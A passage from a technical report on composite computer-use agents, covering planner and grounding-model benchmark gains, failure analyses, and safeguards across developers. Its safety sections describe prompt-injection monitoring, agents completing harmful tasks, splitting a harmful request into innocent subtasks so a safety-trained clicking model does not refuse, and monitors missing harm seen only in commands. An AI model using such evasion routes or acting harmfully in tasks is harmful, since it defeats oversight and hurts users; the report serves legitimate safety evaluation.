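| Agent S3 | GPT-5 | 1 | 62.6% |
| Agent S3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 66.0% |
| Agent S3 | GPT-5 | 10 | 69.9% |
| Agent S3 | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 72.6% |

The largest gain came from attaching o3 and a scaffold to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which doubled its score, adding 28.6 points. Later changes added another 16.6 points, about five of them from new planners and the rest from code and repeated attempts. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 added 2.4 points, and moving to Agent S3, which can write code, added 4.2. Making ten attempts with GPT-5 and keeping the best added 7.3, and giving half of those attempts to Opus 4.5 added 2.7.

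The gain credited to each change depends on the order of the changes, as in the Shapley example. With one attempt per task, Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5 by 3.4 points, not 2.7. The planner also affects how much the other techniques achieve, since making ten attempts helps only if some of them succeed.

Using GPT-5 instead of o3 as the planner also helps more in some scaffolds than in others, adding 2.4 points in Agent S2.5 and about 8 in GTA1. Noise could explain some of the difference, and the special spreadsheet instructions GPT-5 gets in GTA1 may explain more. A planner that scores well in one agent may therefore help less in another.

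Scores differ much more when the planners differ more in ability. Agent S3's score with one attempt ranged from 33.3% with the released Qwen3-VL model to 66.0% with Opus 4.5. If both versions used the same grounding model, changing the planner alone nearly doubled the score. Some of the difference may come from the code that the stronger model writes.

UiPath's agent shows the planner's contribution more clearly, because it makes one attempt per task and has no coding tool. The September 2025 version, with GPT-5, completed 53.6% of tasks within 50 steps. Three months later, the version with Opus 4.5 completed 64.4% within the same limit, about 40 more tasks, and 67.1% within 100 steps. The leaderboard doesn't show whether UiPath kept UI-TARS-1.5 for grounding or changed anything else. If UiPath changed only the planner, its agent reached 67.1% using a downloaded model that had scored 27.4%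 by itself and received no further training.

An agent's score can keep rising while the grounding model contributes less, because a planner that clicks well has less to gain from a separate model. Adding Agent S2's scaffold and grounding experts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score on the original OSWorld by 11.7 points, from 22.0% to 33.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already scored 26.0% alone, gained 8.5 points. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% alone, 4.5 points more than Agent S2.5 with GPT-5.

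### Supplying a perfect plan

SeeAct's researchers had a person carry out GPT-4V's plans to measure how much perfect clicking would add. In *Prune4Web*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the opposite test, giving correct plans to a web agent that had to find the elements. The agent's planner works from a screenshot and writes a small subtask, such as "Find the destination field". A second model writes keywords for a program that searches the page's code and shortlists 20 elements, and a third model picks one.

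With correct subtasks, the agent chose the right element 88.3% of the time. With subtasks from its own planner, a 3-billion-parameter model, the agent's accuracy was 42.2% to 46.0% on the standard Mind2Web test sets. Bad subtasks probably account for much of that drop, but the results come from different test sets, so the difference does not measure the planner's errors exactly. GPT-4o wrote the correct subtasks while labelling the data, and its wording may have pointed to the target more clearly than any planner could without knowing the answer.

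The same paper reports a direct test of adding a planner, on live websites. Completion rose from 36.8% to 42.1% with GPT-4o and from 21.1% to 26.3% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. These percentages are all multiples of 1/19, so each gain was apparently a single task, which is far too small to show how much a planner helps.

Zhang and colleagues compared three separately trained models with one model trained for all three jobs. In the test of new tasks, the single model chose the right element on 58.4% of steps, against 46.0% for the separate models. Training the parts together can therefore help, but these were all small models with the same starting point, so the result doesn't show that one small model would beat a much stronger planner from another developer.

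### Why runs fail

Counting the causes of failed runs gives another measure of what planning is worth. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, had GPT-5.4-mini attempt 316 OSWorld tasks, with 50 steps each. The model did its own planning and clicking. Another language model then examined the records and attached as many of four labels as applied:

- Cognitive failure, such as following the wrong step of a plan or stopping too early, occurred in 82.6% of the cases.
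- Misreading the screen, such as believing that a menu was open when it was closed, occurred in 73.1%.
- Missing a hidden operation, such as a command inside an unopened menu, occurred in 67.1%.
- Grounding error, in which the model chose the right target but clicked in the wrong place, occurred in 27.5%.

On 50 tasks from WebForge, a benchmark of web tasks, grounding errors occurred in 70.0% of the cases and hidden operations caused trouble in 8.0%. Choi and colleagues attribute this to web pages that pack many small targets together and leave most controls visible. Whether planning or clicking is the main problem therefore depends on the software.

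The percentages add up to far more than 100, so they can't be used to divide responsibility for the failures among the causes. A run with both a cognitive failure and a grounding error might still fail after a better model fixed one of them. Experiments that swap a model have the advantage of measuring how many more tasks the agent completes.

Some failures are neither planning nor grounding errors. In the *OS-MAP* experiments, about 15% of failures involved agents not following the required output format or using an action that did not exist. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet issued a command to open the file manager when it could use only the mouse and keyboard. A scaffold that corrected such commands might have raised the score without a better planner or grounding model.

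Choi and colleagues also found that help with planning can make clicking worse. When they gave GPT-5.4-mini full screenshots from relevant past runs, cognitive failures fell from 82.6% to 75.0%, but grounding errors rose from 27.5% to 36.1%, apparently because the extra images distracted the model. Cropping the images to the area around each past action avoided the problem. A composite agent might also avoid it, since its grounding model would receive only the current screenshot, but they did not test one.

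Tests of phone agents show how much planning depends on knowing the particular app. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 agents the same goals in different apps, such as setting an alarm in several clock apps. Two of the agents paired a frontier planner with UI-Venus-72B for grounding. The other 11 completed an average of 38.7% of tasks in apps from an older benchmark and 27.3% in new apps. The averages for all 13 were 43.6% and 31.4%, so the two composite agents must have averaged about 71% in the older apps and 54% in the new ones.

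Agents that combined a planner with a separate grounding model scored much higher than the other agents on average, but their scores also fell by 12.8 to 27.3 points when the apps changed. The grounding model can find a button from a description, but the planner first needs information about which buttons the app has and what they do.

Tran and colleagues then tested whether a general plan would help. A model wrote a short list of subgoals for each task without seeing the app, and five agents attempted the tasks with and without the list. The subgoals raised success by 3.2 points in five categories of app and lowered it by 3.5 points in the other five. In the categories where they helped, 265 runs changed from failure to success and 193 changed the other way. Subgoals such as "open the alarm list" apparently give these agents little new information, and can mislead them when they don't match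 how an app works.

The researchers also had Gemini label 4,529 failed runs as planning failures, grounding failures, a mix of the two, or one of three other types. The proportions varied by app even when the goal stayed the same. Any figure for the planner's share of failures therefore depends partly on which apps the researchers chose.

Long tasks depend more on the planner. *FlashAdventure* (2025) tests agents on 34 old browser adventure games, which people finished 97.1% of the time in an average of 1,142 steps. On average, players used a clue 251 steps after finding it. The paper attributes the agents' failures to weak planning, poor perception of unusual layouts and a lack of lateral thinking. Agents made more progress with a memory for clues but remained far behind people. A better grounding model might help with the unusual layouts, but it receives only the current screenshot, so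 it cannot connect what is on screen to a clue found hundreds of steps earlier.

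## Which safeguards apply when planner and grounding model come from different developers?

In a composite agent, most of the protection against harm comes from the planner, the company that runs the planner, and the author of the scaffold. The grounding model adds little, because it doesn't receive enough information to recognise a harmful task. Safeguards can act at four points:

- The planner can refuse a request or stop partway through a task.
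- A company that runs the planner on its own servers can scan what users send and close the accounts of those who break its rules.
- The scaffold can ask the user to confirm an action, block certain websites or confine the agent to an isolated machine.
- The grounding model can decline to return a point.

A company that sells a finished agent controls all four. When the planner and the grounding model come from different developers, a third party often writes the scaffold, which then has safeguards only if that third party adds them.

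### What a grounding model can know

A request for "the Send button" is the same whether the email contains meeting minutes or a fake invoice. If the two screens also look the same, a rule that makes the grounding model refuse one click will make it refuse the other.

In practice the screens may differ, since the text of the email is often visible, and a developer could in principle train a grounding model to react to it. But the facts that make a task harmful are often somewhere else, such as on an earlier screen or in the user's request. *SEAM* (2026) is a benchmark of such cases, including allergies and medication interactions, where an agent can spot the hazard only by combining two facts that are harmless separately. The paper concludes that computer-use agents know about the harm and commit it anyway. Seeing every screen is therefore not enough to prevent harm, and a grounding model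 doesn't see every screen. *AgentHazard* (2026) makes a similar point about sequences of actions that are acceptable individually but harmful together.

A grounding model may not produce written reasoning for a monitor to check. For example, the *UI TARS* documentation describes a "grounding" mode that outputs only an action.

### The same planner inside and outside a product

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards in a finished product, the web-browsing agent Operator, which OpenAI launched in January 2025. In an internal test, Operator's model refused 97% of tasks involving illicit activity. OpenAI also blocked some websites and had Operator decline high-risk tasks such as bank transactions. Before an action with outside effects, such as sending an email, Operator asked the user to confirm. In a test on 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases that required confirmation.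 On email services, it paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

A separate monitor looked for prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in an email is disguised as an instruction to the agent. The monitor caught 99% of 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens. After testers discovered new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in one day. A developer can make such a fix for all users only while it runs the system itself.

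In March 2025, OpenAI let outside developers build on the same model. It warned that developers could change the system message, the standing instructions sent with every request, making it easier to get the model to break the rules. It also expected mistakes outside the browser to do more harm and misuse to happen on a larger scale. OpenAI kept its checks for prompt injection and sensitive websites and expanded its monitoring, but it advised developers to supervise the model and isolate the machine it runs on.

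OpenAI's current developer guide explicitly makes the developer's application responsible for permissions. The application should limit which sites the agent can reach, ask the user before purchases and destructive changes, and check the result without relying on the model's own report.

A composite agent typically uses its planner as a plain text-and-image service, without the provider's own computer-use tool. Some protections come with that tool. In an earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic said it would automatically run classifiers for developers who use its computer-use tools. If a classifier flags a possible prompt injection in a screenshot, it steers Claude to ask the user before continuing. The 2026 version, Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, also describes an extra layer of defence for users of the tool. A composite agent with Claude as its planner probably lacks this layer,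 which leaves its user less protected against malicious web pages.

Anthropic's own product, Claude Cowork, has more safeguards. According to Anthropic's support pages, it works in a temporary environment on the company's servers, and classifiers scan all untrusted content that reaches the model. Anthropic adds that this isolation doesn't limit what Claude can do through access the user has granted.

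| Safeguard | Developer's own product | Same planner in someone else's composite agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals from training | Yes | Yes, but the scaffold's author writes the system message |
| Account rules and misuse monitoring | Yes | Yes, on requests to the planner |
| Injection checks | Yes | Perhaps not, if they come with the provider's computer-use tool |
| Confirmation before risky actions | Built in | Only if the scaffold's author adds it |
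| Blocked sites and isolated machine | The developer decides | The scaffold's author or user decides |

The planner's provider still receives every request, so it can detect much of what an agent is doing even when another developer's model does the clicking. If the user runs a released planner locally, the safeguards in the second row of the table no longer apply.

### What developers say when they release small models

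ByteDance Seed (2025) announced UI-TARS-1.5 as an agent that can carry out varied tasks in a virtual environment. The model's documentation lists misuse among its limitations and mentions that the model can get through authentication challenges such as CAPTCHAs. A comparison by Microsoft researchers shows that the model rarely refuses requests.

*Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) presents a native agent for web tasks with released weights. The developers trained it to refuse harmful tasks and to stop at "critical points", before it uses personal data or does something hard to reverse without the user's permission. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused on two tests.

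| Model | AgentHarm-Chat | WebTailBench-Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 84.6% | 69.3% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 3.8% | 17.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 3.8% | 5.4% |

Fara-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B are the same size and were built from the same base model, so the gap between them comes from training. A small released model can refuse about as reliably as a commercial one if its developer trains it to. Awadallah and colleagues note that their training data resembled the second test, which may have helped Fara-7B on it.

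In a test on 23 tasks with a critical point, Fara-7B stopped in time on 19. Of the other four, two involved marking an email as read and one involved liking a post as the user had asked. In the fourth, Fara-7B published a post without confirmation.

Its successors, which Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues present in *Fara-1.5* (2026), refused all 111 tasks in WebTailBench-Refusals. However, the researchers had trained them on new versions of the same harmful tasks written by a language model. The result therefore shows that the models recognise familiar kinds of harm in different words, but it is little evidence of how they handle unfamiliar kinds.

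Microsoft's other protections are in its interface, MagenticLite, which logs every action, lets the user stop the agent, and separates the browser from the rest of the machine. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them in a different scaffold gets none of these protections unless they rebuild them.

Whether Fara-7B refuses a harmful task also depends on how people use it. Awadallah and colleagues consider it plausible to use the model as a grounding tool inside a larger system. In that role it would not receive the whole task, so despite its training on harmful tasks, it would have little information for recognizing one.

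### Tests with openly harmful requests

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CUAHarm, a benchmark of 104 tasks. Half are harmful computer operations, such as disabling a firewall, and half are harmful requests of the kind people type into chatbots. The agent has 15 steps on an isolated machine, and for the computer operations a script checks whether the damage happened. Tian and colleagues ran the same models through a text terminal and a graphical interface.

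| Model | Completed, terminal | Refused, terminal | Completed, graphical | Refused, graphical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 55.8% | 21.2% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 28.9% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.9% | 36.5% | 17.3% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.6% | 30.8% | 53.8% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.4% | 1.9% | 88.5% | 0.0% |

In tests by Tian and colleagues, GPT-4o completed none of the 52 computer tasks through the graphical interface, but it refused only six. It failed mostly because it operated the interface poorly. The tests did not pair GPT-4o with a separate grounding model, but such models greatly raise its success on ordinary tasks, so its score of zero is not evidence of a working safeguard.

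Refusal rates also vary between versions of the same planner. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 61.5% of the tasks through the graphical interface, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 23.1%. Upgrading the planner in a composite agent may therefore weaken its main safeguard.

Two planners with released weights also took part. In the terminal runs, none of which needed a grounding model, Llama 3.3 70B completed 65.4% of the tasks and refused 9.6%, while Mistral Large 2 completed 80.8% and refused 1.9%. Both refused fewer tasks than GPT-5 or any of the Claude models, but Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro refused no more than Mistral Large 2.

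UI-TARS-1.5 completed 42.3% of the same 52 tasks and refused two (3.9%). The average for general models using the graphical interface was 28%.

Safety training that works in a chat window can fail in an agent. On the 52 chatbot-style requests, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a harmful answer 4% of the time as a chatbot and 21% as an agent. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 10% and 44%. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to the system message, which told the agent it could use a terminal. But the chatbot runs used the companies' own websites, whose safeguards may explain part of the gap. Either way, the results suggest that a planner's record as a chatbot is a poor guide to its behaviour in another developer's scaffold.

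The same researchers tested whether a language model could monitor agents as they worked. On average, monitors flagged 77% of the harmful tasks. They did worse when they received only the agent's commands, without its instructions and reasoning. In one example, a monitor detected from the agent's reasoning that it was copying image files to another folder in order to steal them, but classified the copy commands alone as harmless. A planner's provider has the instructions and any reasoning the planner writes, while a company hosting only the grounding model would have even less information than the monitor that received only commands. The 77% covers harmful tasks only, so it doesn't show how often a monitor would interrupt legitimate work.

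### Harmless requests that end in harm

In CUAHarm, the user's request itself is harmful, so the planner can refuse it. Other benchmarks cover harm that arises while the agent is working. According to *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), OS-Harm covers deliberate misuse, prompt injection and the agent's own unsafe behaviour, and RiOSWorld separates risks in the user's instructions from risks in the environment. *OSGuard* (2026) focuses on ordinary tasks with no attacker, and judges both single actions and whole runs.

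*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-BLIND, the most useful benchmark for comparing composite and native agents. It has 300 tasks in the OSWorld environment, all with innocent instructions. The harm comes either from something on the screen, such as a fake login page, or from doing the task itself, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords. An agent attempts each task three times, and the task counts as harmful if any attempt does damage.

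The table gives the share of the 300 tasks that ended in harm, combining Ding and colleagues' separate scores for the two kinds of task. In CoAct-1, a planner assigns short subtasks and a second model carries out each one in up to five steps. The researchers switched off CoAct-1's coding agent.

| Agent | Planner | Model that clicks | Tasks ending in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | itself | itself | 48.0% |
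| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | itself | itself | 73.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | itself | itself | 95.0% |
| CoAct-1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 83.3% |
| CoAct-1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.7% |
| CoAct-1 | GPT-5 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 92.3% |
| CoAct-1 | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92.7% |
| Agent S2 | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.3% |
| Jedi agent | GPT-5 | Jedi-7B | 98.0% |

With GPT-5 as planner, CoAct-1 did harm on one more task with Claude clicking than with UI-TARS, although Claude refuses far more often than UI-TARS when it works alone. When Claude was the planner, CoAct-1 did harm on 22 more tasks with Claude clicking than with UI-TARS, presumably because Claude is better at finishing the work. Putting a safety-trained model in the clicking role therefore made these agents no safer. The choice of planner mattered more, since CoAct-1 with UI-TARS clicking did harm on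 27 fewer tasks when Claude planned than when GPT-5 did.

Ding and colleagues conclude that combining models makes agents less safe in general. Their best evidence is for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which did harm on 73.0% of tasks alone and on 90.7% when it filled both roles in CoAct-1. But Claude alone had 15 steps while CoAct-1 could use up to 25, so some of the increase may come from the extra steps. They did not test GPT-5 alone, so we can't tell from the scores of Agent S2 and the Jedi agent whether the pairing made GPT-5 more dangerous.

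Nearly all of CoAct-1's refusals came from the planner before it had assigned any work. To find out why the clicking model so rarely refused, Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Claude had refused when working alone but not as the clicking model in CoAct-1. When they reran Claude alone on the users' original instructions, it did harm on 27.9% of these tasks, compared with 79.1% when it received the planner's subtasks instead. The subtasks left out the purpose that made the situation look suspicious. A pure grounding model receives only one phrase at a time, so it gets even less of that context.

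In a test on 80 tasks, the planner refused 15 when it had to describe the entire job in one instruction, compared with 5 when it handed over two steps at a time. This result suggests keeping the safety check where the whole request is available.

A scaffold's author can also add a defence. Telling the model to look out for harm cut the harm rate of Claude 4.5 Opus from 100% to 50% on 50 difficult tasks, but that of UI-TARS only from 96% to 90%. MirrorGuard, a program that checks and rewrites an agent's reasoning as it works, cut UI-TARS's rate to 70%. It cut the rate of EvoCUA-8B, another released model, from 100% to 24%, but EvoCUA-8B then refused 17 of 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks. Ding and colleagues could not use MirrorGuard with Claude, because Anthropic doesn't give outsiders access to the model's raw reasoning. Scaffold authors can therefore use some defences with released weights that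 they can't use with a closed planner.

OS-BLIND targets cases that refusals miss, so harm rates are much higher on it than on OS-Harm. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did harm on 9.0% of OS-Harm's tasks and 73.0% of OS-BLIND's.

### Misplaced clicks

An agent can also do harm by accident while carrying out a legitimate plan. When OpenAI tested Operator's model on 100 typical requests without safeguards, the model made 13 mistakes, five of them hard to reverse or potentially serious. It sent one email to the wrong person and ordered the wrong food. Having the model ask users for confirmation reduced the risk by about 90%.

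Operator uses one model to both plan and click, so these errors include both planning and grounding failures. Wang and colleagues give examples of grounding errors in *GUI-Perturbed*. One model, asked to click "Egypt", clicked the arrow beside the word, and another clicked the label of the "First Name" box instead of the box itself. Such errors are harmless on a form, but *SeerGuard* (2026) points out that one wrong tap on a phone can buy something or delete data.

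Confirmation prompts work less well against grounding errors in a composite agent because the user approves the planner's description of the action, not the point the grounding model returns. If the planner asks "Shall I archive this message?" and the user agrees, the grounding model may still return a point on the Delete button next to the Archive button.

A grounding model also gives no warning that it is unsure, since it returns two numbers whether it is certain or guessing. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, estimate its uncertainty from outside. They ask the model for the same click ten times with some randomness switched on, group the points into regions of the screen, and score each region by how densely the points fall there. If S₁ and S₂ are the two highest scores, pᵢ is each region's share of the total, and M is the number of regions, they calculate:

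- ambiguity between the top two regions: 1 − (S₁ − S₂) / S₁
- spread across all regions: −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log M
- lack of concentration: 1 − Σ pᵢ²

SafeGround combines three measures of uncertainty into one score, and the agent clicks only if the score is below a threshold. Otherwise, the agent passes the request to a stronger model. For two regions with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the measures are 0.11 (the smaller share divided by the larger), 0.47 (the entropy in bits) and 0.18 (one minus the sum of the squared shares). With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, they rise to 0.67, 0.97 and 0.48.

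The person running the agent chooses the largest acceptable share of wrong clicks. SafeGround then uses examples with known answers to pick the most permissive threshold that stays within that limit with high probability. If 20 of the 100 clicks accepted at a given threshold in these examples were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 28%, so that threshold would satisfy a limit of 30% but not 25%.

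The method works with any grounding model, including GTA1-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, because it needs only the model's outputs. Combining Holo1.5-7B with Gemini this way raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro to 58.66%, 5.38 points above Gemini alone. But the limit in that test allowed up to 34% of accepted clicks to be wrong, which is much too high for payments. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's real screens resemble the examples.

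A scaffold can also check the click. In one of OpenAI's sample programs, the application looks up the permitted button's position just before clicking and stops if the click would land outside the button. This catches a misplaced click whichever model produced it, but it works only where the program can read the button's position from the page. SeerGuard instead uses an 8-billion-parameter model to predict what an action will do before the agent carries it out.

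Checks of this kind matter for security too, because a tampered grounding model could misdirect every agent that uses it.

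## Can the risk of a grounding model be assessed without its planner?

A developer can assess only part of a grounding model's risk without its planner. Without one, the developer can measure how often the model hits the right target, whether it declines impossible requests, and whether a downloaded copy still matches the original. But how much harm the model makes possible depends on the planner, and users can attach a better one long after the developer has given up control of the weights.

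### Four ways to test a release

A developer can test its grounding model alone, with one fixed planner, with the strongest available planner, or with an allowance for future planners. The scores Savarese and colleagues report for GTA1-7B show how much the results differ. In the table, GPT-5 represents the strongest available planner.

| Test | Result for GTA1-7B | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
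| The model alone | Hits 67.7% of OSWorld-G targets | Whole tasks |
| One fixed planner (o3) | Completes 53.1% of OSWorld-Verified tasks | Planners that are stronger than o3 or refuse less |
| Strongest planner of the day (GPT-5) | Completes 61.0% of the same tasks | Planners released later |
| Later planners plus a safety margin | No score, only a forecast | A sound basis for the size of the margin |

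Testing the grounding model alone takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but single-click accuracy is a poor predictor of success on whole tasks, as the comparison of GTA1's two sizes showed.

A fixed planner lets developers compare grounding models fairly, which is why Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o and a deliberately plain scaffold. But a weak planner makes a grounding model look less capable than it is. Jedi-7B scores more than 20 points higher with o3 than with GPT-4o.

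Testing a grounding model with the strongest available planner comes closer to showing its worst-case risk, provided that "strongest" means completing the most harmful tasks. A planner that scores high on ordinary tasks may refuse many harmful ones. In CUAHarm, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed far more of the harmful tasks than GPT-5. A tester would therefore have to try several planners, including some that rarely refuse, and record the worst result.

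The argument for a safety margin comes from research on how much AI models improve after their initial training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques such as giving a model tools, building an agent around it, or having it write many answers and picking the best. It expresses each improvement as the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. In one example, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a checking model chose among them. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train.

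Most of the techniques in the review improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the one-off cost of adding them was typically below 1% of the cost of the original training. The estimates are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments. They also point out that the method doesn't work for many agents, since a bare language model can't do an agent's tasks. The same problem applies to a pure grounding model, which completes no tasks without a planner, so no amount of extra training compute would match the effect of attaching one.

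Davidson and colleagues conclude that safety testers should use the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound, because better enhancements will follow. A developer can allow for this by taking protective measures before a model reaches the level of concern. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time.

They add that a developer can use a smaller margin if it monitors how people use the model and intervenes when a risky enhancement appears. The developer of a released grounding model can't do that, so it needs a larger margin. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers of released models should act at lower levels of measured capability than developers who keep control. Their framework covers only general-purpose models near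 the frontier, so it excludes a grounding model with 7 billion parameters, even if an agent built around that model performs close to the frontier.

Nobody has a good way to decide how large a margin to leave for better planners. Simular's agents rose from 56.0% to 62.6% on OSWorld-Verified between July and October 2025, probably without a change of grounding model. They would have exceeded a five-point margin on the July score in about two months. Allowing for any future planner would mean assuming that the agent completes every task, which would block every release.

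### What one release adds

All four tests measure what an agent can do, but a developer also needs to know how much of that its own release would change. Let v(P, G) be the share of benchmark tasks that an agent completes with planner P and grounding model G. This is the pair's absolute capability. The marginal gain from releasing G is

v(P, G) − v(P, G₀)

where G₀ is the best alternative that the public already has. The table works this out for o3 on OSWorld-Verified, with 100 steps.

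| Grounding model used with o3 | v(o3, G) | Gain over o3 alone | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (o3 clicks for itself) | 23.0% | – | – |
| Jedi-7B | 51.0% | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| GTA1-7B | 53.1% | 30.1 | 2.1 |
| GTA1-32B | 55.4% | 32.4 | 2.3 |

Jedi-7B and the two GTA1 models together raised o3's score by 32.4 points, or about 120 tasks. After Jedi-7B's release, each GTA1 model added only about eight tasks. Without GTA1, anyone could still have run an agent that completed 51.0% of the tasks.

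Even the small gains may not come from the grounding models. GTA1's sampling and judging, which Jedi's agent lacks, added almost as much on the original OSWorld. Yutori's copy of the official results also lists the GTA1 agent as able to run code and the Jedi agent as unable to. GTA1 leads with 100 steps, but with 50 steps Jedi-7B leads by 50.6% to 48.6%.

A two-point difference is also about as large as the variation between runs. If GTA1's scores vary as much as Agent S3's, a developer would need about four runs of each agent to distinguish a real 2.1-point gain from chance. Agent S3 cost 72 cents per task with GPT-5, and at that rate the eight runs would cost about $2,000 in model fees. This is little compared with the cost of training a model, but the published comparisons of GTA1 with Jedi use single runs.

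Jedi-7B's gain of 28.0 points is too large for the opposite reason. It uses o3 clicking for itself as G₀, although other grounding models were already available. Xie and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o on the original OSWorld allow a better comparison. GPT-4o completed 5.0% of the tasks alone, 17.0% with Aguvis-72B (a model released earlier), and 22.7% with Jedi-7B. Jedi-7B's gain was 17.7 points over GPT-4o alone but 5.7 over Aguvis-72B. The gain was only 1.6 points over Agent S2, which scored 21.1% with GPT-4o and UI-TARS-72B-DPO, though Agent S2 also had a more elaborate scaffold.

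The marginal gain barely changes as planners improve. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 raised the GTA1 agent's score by about eight points but left GTA1-32B's lead over GTA1-7B almost unchanged. A developer that measured only this lead would miss that agents built on its model had become much more capable.

By 2026, the comparison also had to include whole agents. Holo3-35B, which anyone can download, outscores every composite agent from 2025 on OSWorld-Verified, so someone who can run Holo3 gains nothing on that benchmark by pairing GTA1 with a 2025 planner. A new grounding model would add something only if, paired with an available planner, it beat Holo3 and every other agent the same person could use.

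### Combinations of models that are safe alone

The marginal gain compares finished agents, so calculating it requires a planner. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gives a more general reason to test models together. The researchers paired capable models that refuse harmful requests with weaker released models that refuse less but often fail. Users who split a task between the two succeeded much more often than with either model alone, and the capable model produced nothing harmful. Using a stronger model in either role generally raised the success rate.

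Language models wrote most of the tasks in these experiments, so real attempts at misuse could turn out differently. GPT-4 graded most of the results, but the measured differences were large enough that grading errors are unlikely to explain them. Jones and colleagues conclude that testing one model at a time is inadequate, and argue that developers have to keep reassessing a model for as long as it is in use, because each new model can be combined with the existing ones.

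The finding applies only partly to composite agents. In the experiments, the capable model received harmless fragments of the task, so it had nothing to refuse. In a composite agent, the planner normally receives the whole request and can refuse it, while the grounding model receives the fragments. The danger is greatest when the planner rarely refuses but clicks badly, as GPT-4o did in CUAHarm, because a grounding model would make up for the poor clicking.

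Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, go further and argue that most questions about misuse can't be answered by looking at the model alone. Their main example is a phishing email, whose text may be an ordinary message asking the recipient to open a link before a deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never receives, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They therefore want most defences placed where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners.

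They make an exception for output that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. A grounding model outputs a pair of coordinates, which never falls under this exception, so their argument applies more strongly to grounding models than to the chatbots they had in mind.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers will look hard for misuse they can't fix. Suppose a company builds the most effective harmful agent it can around its own grounding model and finds that the agent works. Changing the grounding model would not help, so the company would have to cancel the release or publish a model it knows to be useful for harm. It would be easier not to run the test, so Narayanan and Kapoor prefer outside testers.

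Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some protections work best inside the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements for either side are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say their argument is weaker for accidents than for misuse. A misplaced click is an accident, and a tester can measure how often a grounding model misplaces clicks.

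### What a developer can test alone

A flaw in a grounding model affects every agent that uses it, so one test of the model can replace many tests of agents. Tse and colleagues describe the problem more generally, writing that when many products depend on a few released models, a single flaw causes failures in all of them. Users of a released model don't have to install a corrected version, so finding a flaw before release matters more than it would for a hosted model.

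Accuracy is the easiest property to test, but a single figure is misleading because the result depends on how the target is described. A developer that publishes scores for both the original and the rewritten OSWorld-G instructions gives agent builders a rough idea of how accurate the model will be with a vague planner and with a precise one. It can also publish results by type of target, since a miss matters more on a "Delete" button than on a search box.

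Testing whether a model declines when the target is missing also requires no planner. GTA1 scored zero on this test, so the scaffold of any agent built on it must check for missing targets.

A user can test for tampering by computing a checksum, a short code derived from the file's contents, and comparing it with the checksum of the developer's published copy. If somebody has deliberately trained the model further, the checksum will differ whether or not the model's clicks have changed. Running the model on a fixed set of screenshots can show changes in its clicks, but would probably miss one that affects only a particular screen. Tse and colleagues add that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it, so testing the original provides little information about the many versions that other people derive from it.

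Many grounding models began as native agents, so they also need to be tested without a planner. UI-TARS-1.5, for example, carried out many of CUAHarm's harmful tasks without a separate planner. Testing only how well it turns descriptions into points would not reveal this. GTA1-7B may also be able to act without a planner, because Savarese and colleagues trained it from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, although their training rewarded only clicks.

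### The most that better clicking can add

There is a way to limit the number of combinations that anyone has to test. Suppose G* is a perfect grounding model, which always clicks exactly what the planner describes. If better clicking never makes an agent worse, no real grounding model can beat it:

v(P, G) − v(P, G₀) ≤ v(P, G*) − v(P, G₀)

The right-hand side depends on the planner and on what is already public, but not on the new model. One experiment with perfect clicking would therefore cover every current or future grounding model paired with that planner.

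SeeAct came close to this experiment by having a person carry out GPT-4V's plans on live websites. This scored about 13 points higher than the best automatic method, so better grounding could have added at most that much.

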